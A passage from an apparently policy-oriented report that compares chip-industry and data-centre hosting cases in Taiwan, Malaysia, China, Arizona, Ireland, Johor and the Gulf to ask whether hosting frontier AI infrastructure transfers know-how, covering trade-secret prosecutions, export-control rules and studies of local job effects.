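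Local suppliers learned to make what the assembly plants needed from them: precision metal parts, automation equipment, and machines for testing and inspecting chips. ViTrox, for example, which two former Hewlett-Packard engineers started in 2000, makes camera systems for finding defects. This fits Javorcik's finding that suppliers gain more than competitors do. Penang would probably not have acquired these skills without the foreign plants, since Malaysia had hardly any electronics industry before they arrived.

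The foreign companies gave their own Malaysian staff harder work over time. Intel added a test plant in 1978 and moved into product design and development in 1990. By 2023 it employed more than 15,000 people in Malaysia and was preparing a plant to stack chips on top of one another, its first advanced packaging plant outside the United States, according to Tech Wire Asia's *How Intel pioneered the semiconductor industry in Malaysia* (2023). Malaysian officials usually put the country's share of world chip assembly and testing at about 13%.

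Malaysia has some fabs, but they make older or specialised chips. In the 1990s the state investment fund backed a fab of its own, SilTerra, using a manufacturing process bought from an American company. SilTerra had not come near the frontier when the fund sold it in 2021. By the time SilTerra began production, TSMC had been making chips for more than a decade and had the customers whose orders pay for each new generation of equipment. The foreign companies in Penang wanted assembly, which Malaysia became very good at, and had no need to do their most advanced fabrication there.

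### Intel in Costa Rica

Intel opened an assembly and test plant in Costa Rica in 1997. In 2014 it announced that it would move this work to Asia, cutting about 1,500 jobs. After seventeen years of assembly, Costa Rica still had no chip maker of its own, and Intel could move the plant easily. But Intel kept its engineering and service centres in the country, so it evidently still valued the local engineers' skills after it no longer needed the factory. It brought some assembly back in the early 2020s, then announced in 2025 that it would move that work to Vietnam and Malaysia.

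### Malaysia tries chip design

Design needs far less capital than fabrication, so it is a more realistic next step for Malaysia. In 2024 the government launched a national semiconductor strategy to create local design companies and train 60,000 engineers for the industry. In March 2025 it agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for access to its processor designs and help in training 10,000 engineers. Arm's designs are in most of the world's phones. Later that year the Malaysian firm SkyeChip announced a processor for running AI models on small devices.

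The Arm agreement looks more like the RCA licence than anything Malaysia did in the 1970s, because the government is paying a foreign company to teach. But ITRI's engineers had to run a factory and sell its output, which quickly exposed anything they had failed to learn. A firm that starts from Arm's finished designs, by contrast, can make a working chip while understanding only part of it. It's too early to tell how much Malaysian designers will learn to do for themselves.

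### What differed

| | Taiwan | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign company's side of the bargain | RCA taught its whole process for a fee | Intel and others ran their own plants |
| Who received the knowledge | ITRI, which passed it on to local firms | The companies' own staff and their suppliers |
| Stage of production | Assembly, then fabrication and design | Assembly and testing, with some design later |
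| State money | Two pilot plants and nearly half of TSMC | Zones, incentives and training, with a state-backed fab much later |

Taiwan and Malaysia differed in at least four ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Taiwan also had other advantages, notably the thousands of engineers it had sent to American universities. The best evidence that the contract mattered is what changed in Taiwan after 1976. Foreign companies had run assembly plants there for ten years without this leading to a successful fab, but ITRI had a working one less than two years after the signing. Earlier local attempts had failed, so it is unlikely that a fab was about to appear anyway.

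SilTerra suggests that public money alone is not enough, at least when it arrives late. The institution that employed the trainees seems to have mattered more. If RCA had trained the same 36 people for its own plant in Taiwan, they would have worked for RCA on whatever it wanted to make there. Because they worked for ITRI, the government could use them to build a second plant and start companies.

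A foreign AI data centre, where local staff mostly look after the building and the machines, is more like a Penang chip plant in the 1970s than like ITRI. An agreement for a host's engineers to spend nine months on a developer's training team would be closer to the RCA licence.

### Luck and hindsight

One might object that Taiwan is an exception. People study it because TSMC succeeded, and they can always find wise decisions in a winner's history. Those involved often agree. Hu told his interviewer not to "mythologize" the story. Yang said "maybe we were lucky" and doubted that anyone would repeat it. Chang needed independent design companies to become a large market, and admitted to SEMI that he had only hoped they would. TSMC lost money in 1987 and again in 1990. A Taiwanese speaker in ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War* describes the whole path as step-by-step improvement that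 looks farsighted only in retrospect.

Government money and ambition have failed elsewhere. Asterisk contrasts ITRI with France's Plan Calcul, a programme of the same period that subsidised French computer companies to compete with IBM but never got them to a competitive scale. Asterisk argues that France aimed straight for the frontier without an industry able to absorb the technology, while ITRI began with chips for watches. That may be right, but such explanations are easy to find in hindsight.

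The objection is strong against the promise that a teaching contract will produce another TSMC, but much weaker against the claim that the contract taught Taiwan to make chips. ITRI's plant was producing working chips at a good yield by 1978, so its engineers had learned to make them regardless of how TSMC later fared.

A harder problem for imitators is finding a company willing to teach them. RCA needed money when it sold Taiwan an ageing process, and its managers had little reason to see a group of 30-year-olds making watch chips as a threat. A frontier AI company has much more to lose by teaching a potential competitor, so a host that wants a similar contract may have to settle, as Taiwan did, for a company that has fallen behind.

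## Advanced chip plants in China and Arizona

RCA taught Taiwan a chipmaking process that was already ageing. Since then, a few countries have hosted plants much nearer the leading edge, whose owners never agreed to teach anyone outside the company. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix run large plants in China, and Taiwan's TSMC runs one in Arizona. These plants are the closest industrial parallel to a frontier data centre. If anything, the host should learn more from them, because their engineers work on the manufacturing process itself, while a data centre's staff mostly look after the machines.

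### Xi'an and Wuxi

Samsung's plant in the Chinese city of Xi'an opened in 2014 and makes NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps data when the power is off. Each new generation stacks the memory cells in more layers. In March 2026 the market research company TrendForce (2026) reported that Samsung would upgrade Xi'an from 128 layers to 236, its eighth generation, and aimed to make its tenth generation, with 400 layers, in Korea that year. By May Samsung was making the eighth generation in Xi'an and building clean rooms there for the ninth, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins V9 NAND Cleanroom Build-Out in Xi'an* (2026). TrendForce estimated that Samsung's Chinese production made up 30 to 35% of the company's flash output in 2025.

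SK Hynix has made DRAM, the fast working memory in computers, at Wuxi since 2006. In January 2026 it finished converting the plant to the 1a generation, which now accounts for about 90% of Wuxi's 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, according to SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026). The plant supplies 30 to 40% of the company's DRAM. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* describes the company's newest generation, 1c, which is two generations after 1a.

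Both plants are about two generations behind their owners' best, but the owners did not choose this gap freely. The 1a process needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip, and export controls keep EUV machines out of China (SemiWiki, 2026). SK Hynix therefore has to do that step elsewhere or find a way around it. The gap alone doesn't show how much the two companies would have held back without the controls.

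Figures on who works in the plants are scarce. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Nears Full Operation of Xi'an Plant 2 in China*, Samsung was recruiting more local engineers in 2021, so at least some Chinese engineers have been learning how Samsung runs a flash plant.

### CXMT and the Samsung recipe

China's biggest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), started in Hefei in 2016, when SK Hynix had already been making DRAM in Wuxi for ten years. CXMT may have hired some people who had worked at the Wuxi plant, but the people in the Korean court cases came from Samsung in Korea.

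The cases centre on a process recipe plan, which lists the 600 or so steps in making a chip, with the equipment and conditions for each. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) on its 18-nanometre DRAM process, which it completed in 2016. Prosecutors allege that CXMT had a written timetable for catching up, called "Project Hefei". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, the plan was to get Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire its key engineers by October and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

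*100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), a Korean news report, retells the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper's account of how the recipe leaked. CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their after-tax pay. Its first recipe was poor, according to Jeon, a former Samsung employee who had moved to Hefei to plan equipment purchases. Then Park, an engineer who had worked on the 18-nanometre process, joined CXMT. Investigators say that before leaving Samsung, Park copied the process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages. After Park arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps again. Park is now on the run in China, so the copying allegation has not been tested at Park's own trial.

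Jeon's evidence also needs some care, because he denied everything at his first trial and confessed on appeal, when confessing could reduce his sentence. He said he was "100%" sure that the recipe was Samsung's because CXMT placed a single order for 1.5 trillion won of equipment in 2018, which he thought no company would risk on an unproven process. That is an inference, though a reasonable one from someone whose job was buying equipment. He also testified that CXMT lacked basic laboratories and did not initially intend to do its own research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026).

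The courts have nevertheless convicted several people:

- **Kim**, a former Samsung department head who ran CXMT's first development team, got seven years in prison and a fine of 200 million won (about $139,000) in February 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. An appeal court cut the prison term to six years. The Supreme Court then sent the case back, ruling that leaking secrets and using them are separate crimes, as Asia Business Daily's *Gang That Leaked Core Semiconductor Technology to China* explains. The retrial in April 2026 ended in six years and four months and the same fine. The court found that Kim had unlawfully acquired Samsung's secrets and given them to CXMT, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*. Prosecutors said Kim received assets worth tens of billions of won in return.
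- **Bang**, who worked for a Samsung partner company, got two and a half years, and another three months at the retrial, for colluding with Kim to pass on an equipment supplier's design data.
- **Jeon** got seven years in April 2026, as Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reported. The court found that he had used Samsung's technology knowing that someone had leaked it. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* put the payment at about $2 million. In October an appeal court reduced the term to five years, according to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.

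Prosecutors indicted Jeon and nine others in 2025. They accuse three members of CXMT's second development team of taking 1.5 to 3 billion won each (roughly $1 million to $2 million) over four to six years, three to five times what Samsung paid. Most of the other defendants deny knowing that the recipe was stolen. They argue that former Samsung engineers worked out the process by pooling their experience and memories.

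Local capability certainly rose. In 2023 CXMT became the first Chinese company to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM, and it now has about 10% of the world market. Both sides say the knowledge came with engineers recruited from Korea. Samsung's Chinese plant is very unlikely to have been the source, because it makes flash, not DRAM. Given how much China was willing to spend, it would probably have developed a DRAM industry without Samsung's recipe, but perhaps several years later.

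### A copied factory and a job applicant

Another prosecution directly concerns Samsung's plant in Xi'an. Prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of stealing company data and blueprints in 2018 and 2019 to build a copy of the plant 1.5 kilometres away. The project employed 200 people but failed when a backer withdrew $6 billion, according to Evertiq's *Former Samsung exec arrested for trying to clone a semiconductor plant*. SamMobile identifies him as Choi Jin-seog, who moved from Samsung to SK Hynix in 2001. He left Samsung long before the Xi'an plant existed, and his expertise came from Korea. It is less clear where the blueprints came from. If someone who worked on the Xi'an building supplied them, hosting the plant did help, but only with the design of the factory, which is easier to copy than the process for making the chips.

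In 2020 Choi founded another chip company, Chengdu Gaozhen, with a Chinese local government. Prosecutors suspect that it also received Samsung's DRAM technology. Chiang and Wu report in *Former Samsung executive leaks DRAM technology to China* that a court ordered his detention again in September 2024, that more than 30 other researchers were under suspicion, and that estimates of the technology's value were as high as $3.2 billion. These are accusations, not findings by a court.

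The clearest leak through a Korean company's presence in China came from an office rather than a factory. An employee at SK Hynix's office there downloaded documents about image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras, from the company's internal server, then printed or photographed them. The Standard reports that some of the information went to a Chinese firm in 2022. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that the employee was looking for a new job at the time, including at HiSilicon, the chip unit of the Chinese company Huawei. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence in August 2026. The secrets did not concern the memory chips that SK Hynix makes in Wuxi, but the employee could get them because the China office had access to files from Korea.

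Court cases are a biased sample, however. Korean prosecutors look for Koreans who took secrets, and they need a document or a photograph to prove it. A Chinese engineer who works at Wuxi for eight years and then joins CXMT, taking only experience, may have broken no law and will never appear in a Seoul courtroom. The cases show that China did not need the hosted plants to get Samsung's DRAM technology, but not how much Chinese engineers learned in those plants.

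### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for its first advanced American plant, and says it has since raised its planned investment from $12 billion to $265 billion. The United States was much better placed to learn than most hosts because it had its own chip makers and about 140,000 people around Phoenix working in jobs relevant to the industry. Yet TSMC could not find enough skilled staff to install its most advanced equipment, and full production slipped from 2024 to 2025, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024).

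TSMC responded by moving people in both directions. It sent American engineers to Taiwan in 2021 for a year and a half of training, and later sent others to learn the 3- and 2-nanometre processes, according to Wccftech. It also brought more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year assignments that were ending in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). The transfer took years even though TSMC wanted its knowledge to reach the host country's workers and could pay for the travel, the teachers and a working factory to practise in. This is good evidence that chip making still depends on tacit knowledge.

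The training seems to have worked. In October 2024 the first plant's early yield was about 4% better than that of comparable plants in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). By July 2026 the plant was contributing to TSMC's profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

| Arizona plant | Process | Volume production |
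|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4-nanometre class) | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Planned by the end of the decade |
| Fifth | Not announced | No date; construction began on 4 December 2026 |

These dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), which also reports that TSMC expects to eventually make chips in Arizona with A14, its next major process after those in the table.

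The yield shows that TSMC can reproduce its process in America, but not that an American company could. The experienced staff work for TSMC, where nearly 90% of more than 83,000 employees and 88% of managers are Taiwanese, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs*. In time, some American engineers will probably take what they have learned to a rival such as Intel. The local staff's skills will be better tested as the Taiwanese engineers go home. If yields hold up and the next plant opens on time without another thousand people from Taiwan, the staff in Arizona will have acquired much of the know-how.

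### Taiwan's lag rule

Taiwan's government wants chip plants abroad to lag behind those at home, but it has changed the required gap several times. It once required chip makers to keep foreign production at least one generation behind, to keep advanced technology out of countries such as China. Officials relaxed that rule in early 2025, as Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions* reported. Later that year the government restored the one-generation lag, known as "N-1". It relied on a new Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act, which lets officials attach conditions to investment abroad but is worded in general terms, according to heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*. The government then moved to "N-2", a two-generation lag, which Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* describes.

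In December 2026 the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, admitted to parliament that no law sets out the N-2 rule, according to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). Wu said TSMC would find its methods hard to recreate elsewhere and had promised to keep its roots in Taiwan. The premier called the rule a shared understanding between government and industry. The legislator questioning them objected that without a legal basis or penalties, companies might move out if Taiwan became unstable.

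TSMC is keeping to N-2 for now, but whether it still will in late 2027 may depend on how one counts generations. Today Arizona makes N4 chips while Taiwan makes N2, which is two generations ahead, with N3 in between. Arizona is due to start N3 in the second half of 2027. Wu told parliament that Taiwan would begin 1.4-nanometre production in that same half-year, which would preserve the gap, but TSMC's own target for volume production of A14, its 1.4-nanometre process, is 2028. Until A14 production starts, Arizona's N3 chips would be two generations behind only if one counts A16, an advanced process between N2 and A14, as a generation of its own.

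Taiwan's government has some practical control, because TSMC needs its approval to invest abroad. By September 2026 the economics ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investment since 2020, about a sixth of the total planned, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). The government can delay the rest or attach conditions to it. It also has to deal with an American government that wants the newest chips made in the United States. TSMC's plans for Phoenix now include a research centre.

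### Keeping know-how at home

An owner can evidently run a plant abroad for years without giving the host its best technology. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have all done so by developing new processes at home and moving them abroad later. This lag has lasted in China partly because of export controls. In Arizona it may shrink under political pressure, so a host with less influence than the United States should not count on the same treatment.

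Holding technology back from a foreign plant does not, however, stop people at home from leaving with it. CXMT seems to have needed both people and documents. If Jeon is right, experienced engineers working from memory produced a poor recipe, and Park's notes made it a good one. But 12 handwritten pages would have been of little use to a company where nobody had run a DRAM line. The equivalent in AI would be a researcher who leaves a developer's headquarters with its training code and joins a team that already knows how to use it. The employer would need money and a job that the researcher would accept, but not a data centre in its country.

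An AI developer can keep its know-how away from a foreign site more easily than TSMC could, because its researchers can stay at home, while TSMC had to send more than 1,000 engineers to Phoenix. A rule like N-2 would be harder to apply to AI models than to chip plants. Moving a plant to the next generation takes new machines and years of work, which gives a government time to object, but a developer can load its newest model onto foreign servers in an afternoon.

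## Cloud data centres in Ireland and Johor

Cloud data centres resemble frontier AI campuses more closely than chip plants do, and some countries have hosted them for many years. Amazon opened a cloud region (a group of linked data centres that customers use over the internet) in Ireland in 2007, and Microsoft opened a large data centre in Dublin in 2009. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, became a major host only in the 2020s, and many of its tenants are Chinese.

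### Ireland's data centres

Irish data centres used 7,663 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Ireland's statistics office, the CSO. That is an average of about 875 megawatts. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 23% in 2025, when they used more than urban households did. They accounted for about three quarters of the growth in Irish electricity consumption over those ten years. IrishCentral reports an estimate that their share will reach almost a third by 2030.

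Most of this computing is ordinary cloud work, such as storing files and running websites and business software. Ireland is therefore a better test of whether hosting builds a local software industry than of whether local engineers can learn frontier training methods from a tenant.

The clearest Irish winners are engineering contractors. Firms such as Mercury and Kirby, which install electrical and mechanical systems, now build data centres in several other European countries. They already had experience from Ireland's chip and drug factories, but the cloud companies probably helped them develop a speciality they could export. Javorcik found this kind of gain among suppliers in Lithuania.

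### Jobs in building and running them

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state's legislature, is the most thorough official study of data-centre jobs. Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's reported data-centre capacity. A typical building of 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) has around 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and needs about 1,500 people on site at its peak. JLARC got these figures from data-centre companies, which have no obvious reason to understate how many people they employ.

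Ireland has about 80 data centres. If they averaged 50 employees each, they would provide 4,000 jobs in a country where about 2.8 million people work. The sites vary in size, so the real number could easily be half or double that, but it would still be a small share of employment.

JLARC also commissioned an estimate of the industry's total effect on Virginia. The estimate uses a model called IMPLAN, which multiplies the industry's spending by standard ratios of jobs to dollars. It adds up direct jobs, indirect jobs at suppliers, and "induced" jobs in the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their pay.

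| Phase | Direct jobs | Indirect and induced jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 35,000 | 24,000 | 59,000 |
| Operation | 4,400 | 10,600 | 15,000 |

The figure of 4,400 direct jobs in operation excludes contractors who work full time in the buildings. JLARC puts the number at over 8,000 when they are included. Construction accounts for four fifths of the 74,000 total, so Virginia has to keep building to keep those construction jobs. George Mason University's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) calls jobs "the most misused number in the debate". Part of the problem is that models like IMPLAN estimate gross effects (*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, 2026), so they don't subtract the work that the same electricians would have found elsewhere.

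Virginia's suppliers have gained, but mostly from constructing the data centres. About 68% of the industry's capital spending goes on IT and mechanical equipment, most of which comes from outside the state, and about 20% on construction. Some makers of electrical and cooling equipment have moved to Virginia or expanded there, and one electricians' union has raised its intake from 300 apprentices per course to 500.

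Industry-funded forecasts can be much higher. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil, cites a projection of 1,860 permanent jobs from one 100-megawatt AI data centre. Scala Data Centers, which builds such sites, and the company Norgás paid for that study. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) puts the operations staff of a typical American cloud campus, drawing 100 to 500 megawatts, at 50 to 200. The Brazilian figure comes from the same family of models as IMPLAN, so it probably includes many jobs outside the data centre.

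### Would the jobs have come anyway?

Data-centre companies look for cheap power, land and fibre-optic cables, and places with these are often growing already. To allow for this, Bahar and Wright studied 93 American counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. They compared each one with a weighted mix of counties that had none but whose employment had previously followed the same path. In May 2026 they reported that private employment was 4 to 5% higher after six years, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county.

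They then roughly doubled the number of data centres in their dataset and compared them with places where a company had announced a data centre and later cancelled it. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* puts the new estimate at 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Employment in data processing rose by 56% over the first decade. Wages did not change, whereas the earlier version had found a rise of about 3%. The two job totals may not cover exactly the same industries, but the fall is too large to ignore. Cancelled sites are a better comparison because a company had judged them suitable. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors.

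Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, approached the problem differently. Their basic equation for each county is

change in log(employment) = β × change in log(data-centre revenue) + error

To keep local booms from distorting the result, they used only the part of revenue growth that they could predict from two measures. The first was the county's distance from old long-distance fibre, multiplied by data-centre growth in China. The second was the county's share of America's urban college population in 1980, multiplied by data-centre growth in the rest of the world. Both measures rely on foreign growth, which a local boom in America could not have caused.

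Alvarez and colleagues estimated β at 0.039 for 1995 to 2020, which means that 10% more data-centre revenue goes with about 0.4% more employment. However, counties with good cables and many graduates may have done well for other reasons. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 0.026 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on data-processing jobs was much more robust to this change. A later version of the paper uses different historical predictors, based on terrain and access points to the fibre network, and again finds gains in total employment and wages.

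The gains also depend on whether an area already has the specialists and suppliers a data centre needs. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* summarises a study by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng in which employment rose by about 3.5% on average after a data centre opened. Counties outside metropolitan areas had no measurable gain in jobs or new businesses, because many of the specialists and suppliers came from elsewhere. An earlier study of Texas by Michael Hicks, which Bahar and Wright cite, found no measurable effect on total employment.

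### Do software companies follow?

Jobs of any kind are a poor measure of whether a host is learning to make AI models. Bahar and Wright's *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), the closest American test of such learning, examines which companies advertised for staff around 99 data centres that big cloud companies opened between 2014 and 2024. For each site, they compared the change in advertising nearby with the change 25 to 50 kilometres away, excluding the cloud companies' own advertisements.

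Other data-centre and hosting firms advertised nearly three times as many jobs within 5 kilometres after the opening. Software publishers and technology consultancies, the categories nearest to an AI developer, showed no significant increase at any distance. Bahar and Wright explain that these firms stay in places such as San Francisco and Seattle, where the skilled people already are. There were hardly any such firms around the rural campuses at Prineville in Oregon and Quincy in Washington State, even after a decade. Some of these estimates rest on few sites, and the paper came out before Bahar and Wright revised their main results, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the findings are consistent with where America's leading AI developers are located, which is mostly in California, thousands of kilometres from the data centres in Northern Virginia.

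JLARC argues that a cluster of data centres can attract related technology firms and help train a regional IT workforce. That may be true of network and hosting skills. But in Loudoun County, the centre of the Virginian cluster, the internet company AOL arrived in 1996, before most of the data centres, so some technology firms there attracted the data centres.

### The offices in Dublin

American technology companies employ thousands of people in Irish offices as well as running data centres there, and the same question arises of which came first. Microsoft came to Ireland in 1985, and Google chose Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003, years before either had a large data centre in the country. Low corporate tax, English-speaking workers and access to the European Union's market are enough to explain the offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened offices in Dublin, although their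 models can run elsewhere. So if skilled staff move from these offices to Irish start-ups, that has little to do with the data centres.

No Irish company has become a frontier developer. Researchers at University College Cork made one notable Irish model, UCCIX, in 2024 by adapting Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to the Irish language. Meta has a large data centre near Dublin, but the researchers could have downloaded the weights in any country. Ireland's example shows that nearly two decades of hosting is not enough to produce a frontier developer. It doesn't prove that hosting is useless, because a country of only about five million people might have had no frontier developer in any case.

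### Johor's landlords and tenants

Singapore, short of land and power, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and approved only a few when it resumed in 2022. Developers went to Johor instead. By July 2026 Malaysia had overtaken Singapore as the region's fastest-growing data-centre hub, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). A complex in Johor had also drawn the country's first protests of their kind. Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, reports a market-research firm's estimate that companies plan 6 gigawatts of new capacity in Southeast Asia, about four times what now operates there, with Malaysia in the lead. Companies often delay or drop such plans.

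One of Johor's biggest data-centre landlords is DayOne, a Singapore-based company that began as the international arm of the Chinese firm GDS. Its financing for Johor reached 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) in October 2026, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a prominent tenant in Johor, and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL has its own campus there with Nvidia chips. A site in Johor can therefore have a Singaporean landlord, a Chinese tenant, American chips and Malaysian technicians.

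### Training a model from another country

American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but for years they did not generally stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. The company sends its code and data to the rented servers, starts and monitors the training run from home, and copies the weights back when the run ends. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours.

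In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They went to train a model on about 300 servers with Nvidia chips that their employer had rented there, and planned to take the finished model home. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. These reports are good evidence that Chinese firms trained models in the region, but they rely on unnamed sources and don't establish which models were trained in Johor.

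Malaysia got rent, taxes and some technical jobs. The Chinese companies already knew how to train strong models, and they got computing power they could not get at home. Even the four engineers with the suitcases did not need to explain their work to anyone in the building. Johor matters for proliferation mainly because foreign companies can use its data centres to build their own capability.

### American and Malaysian rules

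The United States moved to close this route with a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by computing remotely in third countries.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, has two parts that matter for Johor:

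- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that remotely provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.
- Suppliers also need a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

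Richardson and colleagues had pointed out that data-centre operators could keep records and enforce rules on AI companies, including in countries where the American government has no territorial authority. The new rule assigns operators some of that work, which will be hard to do well because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a local partner. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people are shown. ByteDance runs such systems on a huge scale, and an operator that can see only that its servers are busy may struggle to tell whether they are ranking videos or training a language model.

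Malaysia's own rule is narrower. Since July 2025, its trade ministry has required anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through it, to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice. This makes smuggling harder but doesn't restrict foreign tenants that use the chips inside Malaysia.

The American rule may reduce the rent Malaysia earns. Projects that depend on Chinese demand look especially exposed, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). Local developers also can't receive new chips until someone gets a licence, a requirement that doesn't apply to American cloud companies operating in Malaysia. Malaysia could end up with more American-run data centres and fewer locally run ones, where its own engineers have the most control.

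### Malaysia's own models

Malaysians had trained small models before the new rules. The start-up Mesolitica released MaLLaM in January 2024, after training it from scratch on Malaysian text. The largest version had 5 billion parameters and learned from about 90 billion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 5 billion × 90 billion = 2.7 × 10²¹ calculations

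Sixty-four of Nvidia's A100 chips, released in 2020, could train Mesolitica's model, MaLLaM, in about four days at 40% of their rated speed. Mesolitica could have rented that much computing in almost any country, so it did not need the data centre boom in Johor. MaLLaM does show that Malaysia had people who could train a model, though a very small one by frontier standards.

A better case for Johor is ILMU, a model for Malay and other local languages that YTL launched in August 2025 and runs on its Nvidia-equipped campus. YTL's data-centre business gave it the machines and a commercial reason to use them. But YTL can assign some of those machines to its own researchers because it owns them, whereas a landlord that houses ByteDance's servers has no right to use them. ILMU is therefore better evidence for the value of owning the machines locally than for the value of hosting foreign tenants.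 YTL describes the model as home-grown, which could mean that the company trained it from scratch or that it adapted someone else's weights.

### What hosts can ask for

Hosts often bargain as though they need the data centre more than its owner needs them. In Virginia, a sales-tax exemption saved data-centre companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year, or about $116,000 for each of the roughly 8,000 data-centre workers, whose average pay was about $100,000. Virginia did benefit, since the exemption encouraged construction and Loudoun County got 31% of its local revenue from data centres. But the state gave the tax break in return for investment and jobs, not for access to the computing. In Quincy, according to a ProPublica investigation cited by Bahar and Wright, tax exemptions worth more than $300 million brought fewer direct jobs than the companies had promised.

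The revised results from Brookings suggest that some hosts could have asked for more. In counties with the big cloud companies' own campuses, incentives were only about 2% of construction investment, and the companies chose sites mainly for power, land and fibre. A host with plenty of power may therefore be able to make demands instead of offering a tax break. By the same reasoning, a host that lacks these things has less bargaining power. When Virginia lowered the threshold for its tax exemption in poorer areas to 10 jobs and $75 million of investment, very few data centres took up the offer.

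Local purchasing is the easiest term to obtain, at least for construction. Ireland and Virginia both got a good deal of this work.

Reserved computing time would be more useful to local AI researchers. Two per cent of a 100-megawatt site would be 2 megawatts, enough for roughly a thousand modern accelerators. A university could use those to train models far larger than MaLLaM, though nothing near the frontier. Living near some of the world's largest cloud data centres has made little difference to Irish researchers, who have got their supercomputer time mainly from a public centre, ICHEC, and from shared European machines.

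Companies can easily promise large numbers of training places. When Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysian cloud and AI infrastructure in 2024, it also said it would help 200,000 people there learn AI skills. Microsoft can show it has kept this promise by counting certificates. Courses on that scale can teach people to use AI tools and perhaps to run them, but learning to build a competitive model would require something closer to Taiwan's agreement with RCA.

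## American AI data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has more to bargain with than Malaysia or Ireland. It has spare electricity, it builds quickly, and the president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, oversees state funds reportedly worth $1.5 trillion. Sheikh Tahnoun is also the national security adviser and the chairman of G42, the company at the centre of the country's plans to host American AI.

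Emirati leaders also want AI of their own. At a Dubai technology fair in October 2024, Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president, said the country could use American technology while building platforms "that we control, we own". If a country can learn to build frontier models by hosting data centres, the UAE should be among the first examples, but its largest campus is too new to provide much evidence yet.

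### Microsoft and G42

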